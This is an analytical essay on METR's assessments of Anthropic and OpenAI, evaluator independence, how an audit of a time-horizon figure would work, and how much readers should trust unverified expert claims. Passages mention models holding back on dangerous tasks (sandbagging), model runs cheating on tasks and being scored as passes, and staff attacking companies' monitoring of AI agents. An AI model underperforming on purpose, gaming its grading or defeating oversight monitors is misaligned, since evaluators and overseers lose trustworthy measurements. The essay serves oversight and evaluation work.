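The August statement used a different definition, comparing research with AI to the same research without it. METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress before. Suppose that AI made research 1.2 times as fast in the earlier period and makes it 2.4 times as fast now, and that nothing else has changed. The speedup is then 2 times by METR's definition and 2.4 times by Anthropic's. If other causes have also sped up research, as METR believes, they raise METR's figure but not Anthropic's.

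The definitions don't explain everything. Anthropic also wrote a private version of the August report, and METR read both versions. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

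METR's *Updates* show that it published its review of the August report on the same day as its larger assessment. METR concluded, in a passage quoted by KSL, that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". That seems fair. The public statement was accurate if the central estimate was right, but the gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, and a reader of the public version could easily have imagined a figure of 1.3.

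Anthropic's choice of words also matters under its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thinks the November findings show that the company has already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A company whose rules depend on such a threshold has a reason to describe a borderline figure as below it.

METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May, when it found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. METR did not need confidential data to see that the survey was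 too small, so any careful reader can find some faults in a company's case. However, METR could show the August understatement only by comparing the two versions.

McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace of progress in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its policy. The analysis would help outsiders most if it included new data, such as dated scores for the unreleased models or the survey questions with the full spread of answers. Only repeating METR's conclusions would add little, because both organisations drew them from the same data.

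### OpenAI's written assurances about GPT-5

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 depended less on company information. METR measured the model's time horizon itself, but how to interpret the result can depend on how OpenAI trained the model, which METR could not observe. OpenAI therefore answered an "assurance checklist" of points that METR wanted it to confirm.

A developer's written answers can give an evaluator information that testing cannot. If a model fails at a dangerous task, it may be unable to do the task, or its developer may have trained it to hold back, and the failure can look the same either way. If the developer confirms in writing that it did no such training, the evaluator has a reason to believe that the model lacks the ability. If a former employee or a court case later shows that the answer was false, the company will also find it harder to claim a misunderstanding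 than it would with a spoken promise, such as OpenAI's promise not to train on FrontierMath.

But METR could not inspect the whole training process to confirm the answer, and even an honest answer covers only what the company knows. A model might learn to hold back without anyone intending it, and its developer would then sincerely give the wrong answer.

Lucas Sato of METR said that the public GPT-5 report left out specific language and further details from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. He said that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that this kind of review by OpenAI was reasonable for a public report not meant as formal oversight.

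These redactions were much less serious than Anthropic's, since METR's main measurements did not depend on them. Even so, a sceptical reader would most want to see the checklist's exact wording. "We did not train the model to hold back" is a stronger assurance than "we did not intend to train the model to hold back", and the difference could easily be lost in a summary. Anthropic's August statement that AI had not yet doubled its speed was literally defensible, and METR could show that it was an understatement only because METR had also read the private version.

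## Evaluator independence and what an audit would establish

Anthropic invited METR in, decided what METR could read and cut much of the evidence from the published report. Readers who can't see that evidence have to judge how free METR was to reach an unwelcome conclusion. That depends on who pays METR, who gives it access, who its staff know, who controls what it publishes, and how much it shares the outlook of the people it assesses.

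### Money and free access

METR is funded by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its listed donors include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), people from the trading firm Jane Street, and foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts. METR now also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder once wrote, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to such donations if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

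Donors can also have preferences about an evaluator's findings. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that several of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into research on AI risk. People who give because they fear powerful AI may find evidence of rapid AI progress more persuasive than evidence of little progress. This doesn't show that METR's results are biased towards its donors' views, but taking no money from AI companies removes only one source of pressure.

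METR depends on the companies more for access than for money. They give it large amounts of free tokens for evaluations, research and engineering, but it could probably pay for its own tests of public models after raising commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It can't test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees. METR's time-horizon estimates for public models are therefore much less exposed to company pressure than an assessment like the one at Anthropic.

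Evaluators disagree about whether to refuse payment. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly paid for their work, as in established industries. Accountants, for example, take fees from the companies they audit. The danger is that a company can replace an evaluator it dislikes with a friendlier one.

Epoch AI takes money from AI companies. Besides OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's *Support us* lists model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic in 2024. It also lists METR as a client, for help building a software engineering benchmark. METR lists the UK's AI Security Institute among its donors. Epoch AI's index and the institute's cybersecurity horizons are two of the main outside comparisons for METR's trend, so both comparisons come from organisations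 with ties to METR. These ties are a weak reason to doubt the data, since none of the organisations seems to gain much from agreeing with the others.

### Who controls publication

METR has worked with companies under quite different terms, as three of its 2026 publications show.

| METR publication | What the company could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions |
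| Frontier Risk Report on four companies | Decide which of its non-public evidence appeared | Except where noted, redacted nothing important to the conclusions |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed | Remove any non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback but did not change any conclusions. That is reassuring about this review but less so about reviews in general, because a company with a veto can affect which reviews readers see. If a company commissions five reviews and blocks the harshest, the reviewers who wrote the other four can all truthfully say that the company removed nothing from their work.

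Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's account of the process, in which METR wrote a private report for each company and the company then approved the non-public evidence that METR could use in the public report.

METR also restricts what its own staff say about AI developers. Its policy, excerpted in *How we protect confidential information* (2026), tells them not to comment on developers on the basis of non-public information. They may point out that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends. Outside official communication, they should avoid claiming, for example, that no company is close to being able to do a certain task. Companies would be unlikely to share secrets with METR without such rules. But because of these rules, readers can't infer from a lack of criticism that METR's staff have seen nothing worrying at a company.

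In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to looser terms for a new team of evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. They can publish without Anthropic's approval. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can publicly object if it thinks they are excessive.

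The heavily redacted November assessment doesn't show how these terms work, because it began earlier and under separate arrangements. Anthropic might have redacted less of the evidence under the new terms. However, Clubic reports that Anthropic regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets, which are similar to what it removed in November. Outsiders will learn how narrow the categories are when METR's team publishes something Anthropic would rather keep private.

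Not all of Anthropic's evaluators can publish without its permission. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three levels of access, with only METR at the top. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without permission but receive less information than METR. At the lowest level, groups such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish them.

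### Social ties and shared outlook

METR's staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and thinks it understates the problem.

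Some of the ties are very close. METR's Ajeya Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, the OpenAI board member, who also led the research centre where METR began as a team. American accounting rules would bar an accountant from auditing a company if her husband sat on its board. METR can keep one employee away from one company, and its policy is to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its assessments. Friendships across a field where people often change employers are harder to deal with.

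METR's new six-person team at Anthropic has better access than METR had before, but its members now share an office with the people they assess. Anthropic has separated them from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it leaves fewer colleagues who can tell the team members if they are becoming too sympathetic to Anthropic.

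A shared outlook can influence an evaluator even without friendship or payment. METR says on its website that humanity could lose control of AI systems, and many people at the companies it assesses believe the same. Critics disagree about which way this pushes METR. Infobae reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who have criticised its ties. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, whose author worries that superintelligence could cause human extinction, argues instead that outside evaluations have ended up helping AI companies.

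METR has published results that don't suit a group expecting fast progress. Its 2025 trial found that AI slowed developers down, and its March 2026 correction lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models. These results make deliberate slanting less likely, but an expectation of fast progress could still influence choices that are hard to check, such as whether an expert estimates 12 hours or 20 for a task that nobody has timed.

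### Gyges's case against METR

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier AI company give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He named METR as an example and compared the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. Gyges, who writes the newsletter *Very Sane AI*, replied four days later that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it isn't independent enough, it has too few people, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

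Gyges uses accountants as the standard for independence. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would generally count as conflicted. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it had to meet the same legal test. Gyges also finds the proposal itself suspicious because it looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight, though the post praises METR's professionalism and candour.

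METR has not claimed the powers of a regulator. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces a statement in which METR described its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and said it did not yet have formal arrangements with guaranteed access. That answers the charge that METR misrepresents itself, but Gyges was mainly objecting to how Amodei had presented METR.

METR can be useful without any power to give orders. Unlike a bank supervisor, which can force a bank to change course, METR can only tell the public what it finds, but that is valuable if the company can't suppress it. The terms of October 2026, which came a month after Gyges's post, deal with much of the worry about suppression. METR also showed in November that it would criticise its host, when it faulted Anthropic's public August report over the gap between 1.97 and "less than two", which an evaluator too close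 to Anthropic could easily have let pass.

Gyges's other points still stand. Anthropic volunteered for the arrangement, and no law obliges it to continue. The team is also small. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks have whole teams of rotating resident examiners. He would still rather have six evaluators than none.

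The argument matters less for METR's time-horizon chart than for its reviews of companies. If METR's staff were too friendly with Anthropic's, a risk review might be too mild, but it isn't clear whether a time-horizon estimate would be too high or too low. A long horizon is good advertising for a model, but it can also strengthen the case for costly safeguards. METR also needs little from a developer to measure a model that is already public.

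### How a financial audit works

US law bars a public company's auditor from owning shares in the company or keeping the books it will later examine, and requires the partner in charge to hand over to someone else after five years.

The auditor checks samples of transactions in two directions, because each direction can reveal errors that the other misses. She picks recorded sales and looks for the invoices and payments behind them, which can expose sales that never happened. She also picks invoices and looks for each one in the accounts, which can expose transactions that the company left out.

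She also tests internal controls, the company's own procedures for preventing mistakes and fraud. Suppose every large payment needs two signatures. She draws 60 payments at random and finds both signatures on all of them. If 5% or more of the payments lacked a signature, a random sample of 60 would have less than a 5% chance of containing none of them, so she can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 5%, but not that it is zero.

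The audit ends in one of four opinions. An unqualified or "clean" opinion states that the accounts are fair in all material respects, meaning they contain no error large enough to affect a reader's decisions. A qualified opinion states that the accounts are fair except for a particular problem. An adverse opinion states that the accounts are misleading, and a disclaimer states that the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to judge. Investors can sue a careless auditor. A separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects audit firms and can punish them.

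AI evaluation has some of these elements already.

| Part of a financial audit | Closest thing in AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Independence rules with legal force | Policies that evaluators write for themselves |
| Samples of source records | Reviews of the documents and data a company provides |
| Tests of internal controls | Attempts to defeat a company's monitoring of its AI agents |
| A graded opinion | Written reviews with no common scale |
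| Legal liability to readers | Nothing comparable |
| Inspection of the auditors | Nothing comparable |

The tests of controls are the closest match to an audit. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The testers checked whether a safeguard worked instead of accepting the company's description, much as an accountant tests signatures.

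METR's document reviews are further from an audit. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted versions of the report, so METR could see what the public would not. But METR had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims, and has acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. The later review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which they call relatively lightweight, used only Anthropic's internal risk report.

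### Proposals, promises and laws

The most detailed proposal comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched in January 2026 under the policy researcher Miles Brundage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside experts with deep access to confidential information to verify AI companies' claims about safety and security. The auditors would also judge the companies' systems and practices against their own policies, the law and industry best practice.

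They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much an audit can establish, not how safe the company is. Level 1 is the best current practice, and they recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. At Level 2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on what the company tells them and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at Level 4, and METR acknowledged that its own reviews could not rule it out.

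Brundage and colleagues also set out rules for auditors, who would have to disclose financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. People moving between AI companies and auditors would have to observe a waiting period. METR would have trouble with a strict version of the waiting period, because it hires from the companies it assesses.

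Of the proposals, embedded evaluators have moved fastest from idea to practice. In Amodei's version, they would report incidents, verify that companies follow their safety practices and commitments, and help assess how models behave and are trained. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the idea, and UA.News reports that OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement.

The White House accord of September 2026 has the widest corporate support, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. State rules could have more force. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. California's auditor registry covers the auditors themselves, though registering auditors is not the same as inspecting their work.

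All of these schemes focus mainly on whether companies behave safely, and they cover capability measurements as part of that. If a company argues that its model is too weak to help build a weapon, an auditor under AVERI's framework would have to examine the test results behind the argument, but would have no such reason to examine an announcement that the model is the best at mathematics. None of the schemes covers METR's chart, because METR doesn't develop frontier AI.

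They also don't provide a working inspector of evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose one, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The paper's many authors include three employees of METR and one of Epoch AI, both of which such a body might inspect. Those four would know where evaluations go wrong, but somebody else should probably set the final rules.

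### An audit of one time horizon

An audit could also cover a single figure, such as METR's 50% time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. That figure relies on 228 human task times and about 1,370 model runs (six per task).

The auditor would start with the times people took to complete tasks. For tasks that METR timed, she would compare published times with the screen recordings. She would check whether the clock started when the person first saw the task, whether it ran through lunch, and whether the work actually passed. She would then check a sample of recordings against the published data to see whether METR had left out successful attempts without a reason.

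The auditor should check all 31 tasks of eight hours or more and sample the rest, because a single task could change this model's time horizon by hours. If she checked only a random 60 of the 228 tasks, she would have a 74% chance of missing any particular one.

She will find that 26 of those 31 have no measured time. For these she can ask who made the estimate, what they knew about the task and when they wrote it down. The date matters because an expert who knows that a model passed a task may estimate a shorter time for it. She can confirm that METR followed a sensible procedure, but to confirm that a task would take 20 hours, she would have to pay someone to do it.

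She would then have two people rescore a sample of runs without seeing METR's grades. The sample must include ordinary passes as well as the runs that METR's reviewers flagged, because a successful cheat that nobody noticed would have been graded as a pass. If 100 randomly chosen runs contain no scoring errors, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all runs do, which still allows about 40 wrong grades. She should also check every failure on a very short task, because a few of them can shift the whole curve.

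The auditor would then compare what METR left out with a plan written before it saw the results. The plan should state which tasks count, when to drop a human attempt and how to score cheating. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a rule on cheating chosen in advance would have settled whether the headline figure was 11 hours or more than 270 hours. Without such a plan, the auditor would have nothing to check against. METR has no rigid rule for adding tasks, so she could describe how it chose them but could not certify that hindsight played no part. She would also compare the models METR tested with the time horizons it published.

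Last, the auditor would rerun the code and compare it with METR's description of the method. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the code, a penalty on steep curves that did not belong there. Rerunning the code would not have revealed this mistake, but someone comparing the code with the description might have noticed it.

An audit of METR's present records would probably result in a qualified opinion. The auditor might find that METR produced the figure as described, except that she could trace the times for the long tasks only to estimates. METR would need to time people on many more of those tasks to get a clean opinion.

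Even a clean audit opinion would leave much of the dispute about the 12-hour figure unresolved. Barry's lowest estimate for the same model, 5 hours 20 minutes, could pass the same audit if he recorded his steps properly, because both figures can be honest calculations from genuine records. The audit also would not resolve Witkin's complaint that METR's tasks are too tidy to represent real work, or show which of Moss's rival growth curves time horizons will follow.

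### What an audit would cost

Auditing a single horizon need not take very long. If checking a recording takes half an hour and rescoring a run takes an hour, 100 recordings and 200 runs would take 250 hours, or about six weeks for one person. Collecting new human attempts at the long tasks would take about four times as long.

Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle. An auditor would have to see private tasks and recordings of identifiable people at work, which would create another possible source of leaks and another target for attackers. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive in either incident.

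Technology may eventually reduce the need to share secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes tests in which the developer can't see the evaluator's questions. For one of these, a test of a Google model, Google DeepMind staff gave the assurance that the questions were hidden from the developer. An earlier demonstration with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute was much further from real use, because it replaced the frontier model with GPT-2, a model from 2019, and the confidential biosecurity test with five rows of another dataset. Such methods would solve only part of the problem in auditing METR, because somebody would still have to watch the recordings.

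Delay matters more in AI than in accounting. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks. If time horizons double every four months, the longest one grows by about 55% in that time, so people might be asking about a newer model by the time an audit is finished. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding. It would make more sense to audit METR's procedures for measuring time horizons once a year than to delay each new figure for an audit.

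Qualified people are scarce too. Business Standard reports that METR had about 35 employees and was struggling to hire researchers, even with salaries of up to $503,000. The six people at Anthropic would be about a sixth of that staff. An audit of METR should draw on people without close ties to it, which leaves even fewer candidates. But much of the work needs a careful statistician or an experienced programmer, and both are easier to find than a specialist in frontier AI.

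A narrow audit can also make people too confident. Krell says he has seen security audits in which two people find real problems wherever they have time to look, while the rest of the system passes unexamined. If a time horizon were audited, a newspaper could accurately call 12 hours an audited figure, and many readers would think the model can do 12 hours of an employee's work. The auditor could make that mistake less likely by stating how many task times were estimated, and the limits of the tasks, in the same sentence as the opinion.

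## How much an unverified claim should change a reader's mind

Most people who see METR's chart will never read the code behind it or rerun the tests, so they have to decide how much to believe specialists whose reasons they can't fully follow. Philosophers have debated this problem for decades without AI in mind, and researchers in other fields have measured how often published claims hold up when checked.

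### Believing experts without their evidence

Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that some of his beliefs, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, can be rational even though he doesn't have the evidence for them. A layperson may be unable to gather or even understand an expert's evidence, yet have good reasons to think the expert has done the work needed to find out. These reasons add nothing to the case for the claim itself, but Hardwig thinks they are enough to justify believing it.

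He thinks the alternative is worse, because someone who insisted on checking everything personally would have too much to check and would end up with crude and poorly tested beliefs. Scientists have the same problem. One example he gives is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. He adds that scientists don't repeat one another's experiments unless the result is important and something about it looks wrong. By that standard, the lack of a full replication does not in itself count against METR, although its time horizons are important enough to deserve one.

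Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is hiding a mistake or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments directly. His case for deference also assumes that long study of a question helps to answer it. Long study clearly helps with measuring an AI system, but it is much less clear that it helps with predicting the year in which AI will take over research.

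Goldman thought this kind of trust need not be as blind as Hardwig made it sound. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice could justifiably believe one expert over another, and considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments against each other, agreement from other experts, third-party assessments of the experts (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

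A novice can learn something from an argument even if they can't judge its premises. If one side answers every objection and the other doesn't, the first probably knows more. When titotal criticised the *AI 2027* model, readers who couldn't follow the code could still see the forecasters concede several points and pay a bounty. But Goldman warns against giving much weight to quick, smooth answers, because a practised debater can produce them without knowing the subject.

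He thinks track records may be the best evidence. Only a specialist can predict today that an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that date can see whether the prediction was right. A novice can therefore judge an expert by past predictions that have since become easy to check. AI forecasters have made a few such predictions, nearly all about short-term questions.

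Later philosophers disagree about how much this helps. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that novices have little hope of settling an expert dispute by studying the issue themselves, and doubts that they can reliably reach a better justified view when experts conflict. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, is closer to Hardwig and tries to explain how trust can produce knowledge. Mizrahi is the most sceptical, citing evidence in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate than novices', or even than chance.

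Mizrahi's objection applies to METR's judgements under uncertainty, such as an estimate that an untimed task would take a person 20 hours, but not to its counts of how many runs passed a test. METR's experts estimate task lengths better than the objection suggests, since Barry found that about 80% of their estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. The objection is most worrying for long-range forecasts, which have no comparable check.

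### How claims fare in other fields

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported the results of repeating 100 psychology studies from three journals. The original studies found a statistically significant effect 97% of the time, but the replications did so only 36% of the time. The replications also found effects about half as large as the originals.

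A much bigger project called SCORE, which involved 865 researchers, reported its results in April 2026. It sampled papers published between 2009 and 2018 across the social and behavioural sciences, including economics, and checked them by recomputation, reanalysis and replication. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises the project.

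| Check | What the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | 143 papers with usable data | 54% matched precisely, 74% at least approximately |
| Reanalysis | 100 studies, with at least five analysts each | 74% of analyses reached the original conclusion |
| Replication | 164 papers | 49% found a significant effect in the same direction |

Recomputing a result ought to be easy, but getting the data was the main obstacle in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026). Only 24% of the 600 papers had available data, though the researchers rebuilt some of the missing datasets from the original sources.

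The reanalysis result is less reassuring about the size of the effects. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland et al., 2026) reports that only 34% of the new analyses gave nearly the same effect size as the original. Analysts who rated themselves as more expert did not agree with the originals more often. The project also excluded studies whose results it could not first recompute, so the rates of agreement for all published work may be lower.

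In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) found that the typical correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. The replication rate was between 42% and 49% in each field with more than 20 replicated papers, including economics, which did no better than psychology. The overall rate was about half, but it ranged from 29% to 75% across the 13 definitions of success they tried.

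The replications don't show that any given claim by METR or Epoch AI has a 50% chance of being wrong. The replicated papers all reported positive results, usually statistically significant ones, which journals have long preferred to publish. A result that passes the threshold for significance partly by luck tends to shrink when someone repeats the study. A time horizon doesn't have to pass a threshold before METR publishes it. Repeating a test on the same version of an AI model is also easier than finding people who will behave like the volunteers of ten years ago. But AI evaluators face problems that most of those papers did not, including models already exposed to the answers and, as OpenAI and Epoch AI discovered, benchmarks with many faulty questions.

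One of the lessons that carry over is that passing one check is little evidence that a claim will pass the others, since SCORE found only weak relationships among its measures of credibility. METR's time horizons have passed something close to recomputation, but that is little reason to expect them to replicate with new people and new tasks.

Striking results tend to shrink when measured again. If five models have the same true time horizon and METR's measurements of them vary by chance, the model at the top of the chart will be the one with the most favourable error. A new record is therefore more likely to be an overestimate than an ordinary result is, even if METR treats every model alike.

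### From a report to a probability

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a report should change someone's mind. In its odds form, the rule is

odds after the report = odds before it × L

where L is the chance of seeing such a report if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Odds of 4 to 1 mean a probability of 4/5, or 80%.

In an example with made-up numbers, a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. She then reads a report that an evaluator would publish 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so L is 4.

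| What the reader has seen | Calculation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One report | 1 × 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Two independent reports | 1 × 4 × 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| One report and another built on the same data | 1 × 4 × 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| One report and a failed replication | 1 × 4 × ¼ | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The fourth row follows from Goldman's argument about agreement among experts. After seeing one report, the reader should ask how likely the second was *given the first*. If the second writer would have repeated the first report whether or not it was true, L is 1 and the repetition adds nothing. A newspaper that covers only 40% of METR's results also adds nothing if it chooses them without regard to whether they are right, and the same is true of ten such newspapers together.

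Most real cases fall between copying and full independence. Suppose another researcher checks METR's analysis before endorsing it, and would endorse it 90% of the time if the claim were true and 60% of the time if it were false. L is then 1.5, and the reader's confidence rises from 80% to about 86%. Goldman requires only that the experts be partly independent, and someone who reads a colleague's reasons critically can meet that condition. Nguyen and Fithian's work on METR's data is partly independent in this way. They could have found that the horizons depended on a mistake in the analysis, so their agreement with most of METR's results is some evidence that the analysis is sound. It is little evidence that the human times are correct, because they used the same times.

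How much a failed replication should lower confidence in a claim depends on how good the replication was. A large, careful study might fail 20% of the time if the claim were true and 80% of the time if it were false, which gives an L of ¼. A small study might fail half the time if the claim were true and 80% of the time if it were false. L would then be 0.625, and a failure would lower confidence only from 80% to 71%. Most of Tyner and colleagues' replications were large enough to detect the original effects, so chance alone explains few of their failures. A replication can still fail because it differs from the original in some way that nobody expected to matter.

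The starting odds matter too. If the reader had thought the claim only 10% likely, the same report would raise her estimate to 31%, not 80%. People who disagree about whether AI will soon automate research can therefore read the same METR report, agree on how reliable METR is, and still disagree afterwards.

Nobody can calculate the true L for a METR report, and an invented number can make a guess seem more reliable than it is. Estimating L is useful because it requires readers to ask what the organisation would have published if the claim had been false.

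### Signs that a report deserves more weight

Before the SCORE teams ran their replications, they asked groups of people to predict which claims would replicate. According to the Center for Open Science, the groups were right 76% to 78% of the time by the best measures, while automated methods were not consistently accurate. If the groups were equally accurate about claims that replicated and claims that didn't, a favourable prediction would have an L of a little over 3. So people can partly judge a claim's reliability before anyone verifies it. But these groups used structured discussions and prediction markets, and one person reading alone may do worse.

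Open data are probably the easiest sign of reliability to look for. The Center for Open Science reports that checkers in SCORE could recompute, at least approximately, the results of 91% of papers with shared data and code, compared with 38% of papers whose data they had to rebuild. Part of that gap comes from the difficulty of rebuilding a dataset, and careful researchers may also be more willing to share. But publishing data is risky for anyone with something to hide, so shared data give readers some reassurance even before an outsider examines them.

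Published data can reassure readers too much, because the numbers can be wrong and remain unverified until someone checks them. METR's files label which human times are estimates, but a reader who sees an estimate of 20 hours still can't tell whether the task would actually take 10. The files also leave out most of METR's tasks, so they offer no reassurance about those.

Admitting an error is evidence of honesty because it is embarrassing. METR published the correction that lowered its estimates for recent models, and Epoch AI announced that it had found errors in a large part of FrontierMath. An organisation that has published no corrections may have made no mistakes, or it may not have looked for them or reported them. But an admission is also evidence of carelessness, so FrontierMath's users were right to think better of Epoch AI's honesty after the announcement and worse of its original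 review. Readers should give an organisation more credit for an error it found itself and reported quickly than for one it conceded after a critic had published it.

Results that go against the publisher's interest are stronger evidence because the publisher would be unlikely to report them if they were false. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. Among studies with nonprofit sponsors, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

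Those two figures are enough for a rough calculation. Suppose the nonprofit studies were right and the companies tested equally good drugs. Out of 100 company studies, 38 should then have been unfavourable, but only 5 were. The other 95 cover the 62 good drugs and 33 that deserved an unfavourable conclusion. A reader who knows nothing about a drug would give it a 62% chance of being good, and a company study with no unfavourable conclusion raises that only to 65%. An unfavourable one from the company would be close to decisive. (If companies mostly test more promising drugs, their favourable studies deserve more credit than this.)

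A publisher's interest is often hard to identify in AI. When an AI company announces that its model is dangerous, the announcement can look like a confession, but it also advertises how capable the model is. METR's case is clearer, because its 2025 finding that AI slowed developers down did not suit a group that expects fast progress. The finding therefore deserves extra credit for sincerity, but it still rests on a sample of only 16 developers, and one unwelcome result doesn't show that an organisation's other publications can be trusted.

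Describing methods exactly helps because critics can then find flaws in them. If METR had written only that it "fitted a curve" to its results, nobody could have noticed that its code penalised steep curves. A vague report that nobody has faulted therefore deserves less confidence than an exact one that has survived criticism.

Exact results easily mislead people. A figure of "11 hours 59 minutes" sounds precise to the minute, but its confidence interval is very wide. An elaborate simulation, such as the one behind *AI 2027*, can also make a forecast seem more reliable than it is. The detail in that model was valuable because it let titotal find the model's faults, but it was not a reason to believe the forecast date.

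### A horizon, a doubling time and a date

METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours does well on most of these signs, because METR published the runs, described the method and corrected the figure downwards. But how much the estimate should change a reader's mind depends on which claim she is considering. Suppose such estimates are typically off by about a factor of two in either direction, which roughly matches METR's interval. The table compares a true horizon of 12 hours with shorter horizons that she thought equally likely before seeing the estimate.

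| Alternative to 12 hours | How many times likelier the estimate is if 12 hours is right | Probability of 12 hours rather than the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1.6 | 62% |
| 3 hours | 7.4 | 88% |
| 1.5 hours | 90 | 99% |

The estimate is strong evidence that the horizon is longer than an hour and a half on METR's tasks, and weak evidence that it is 12 hours rather than 6. These numbers account only for random error, not for a consistent mistake in the human times. Readers can often rely on an unverified figure if they claim less than it does. "Several hours" is a safer reading of METR's result than "12 hours", and precise enough for many purposes.

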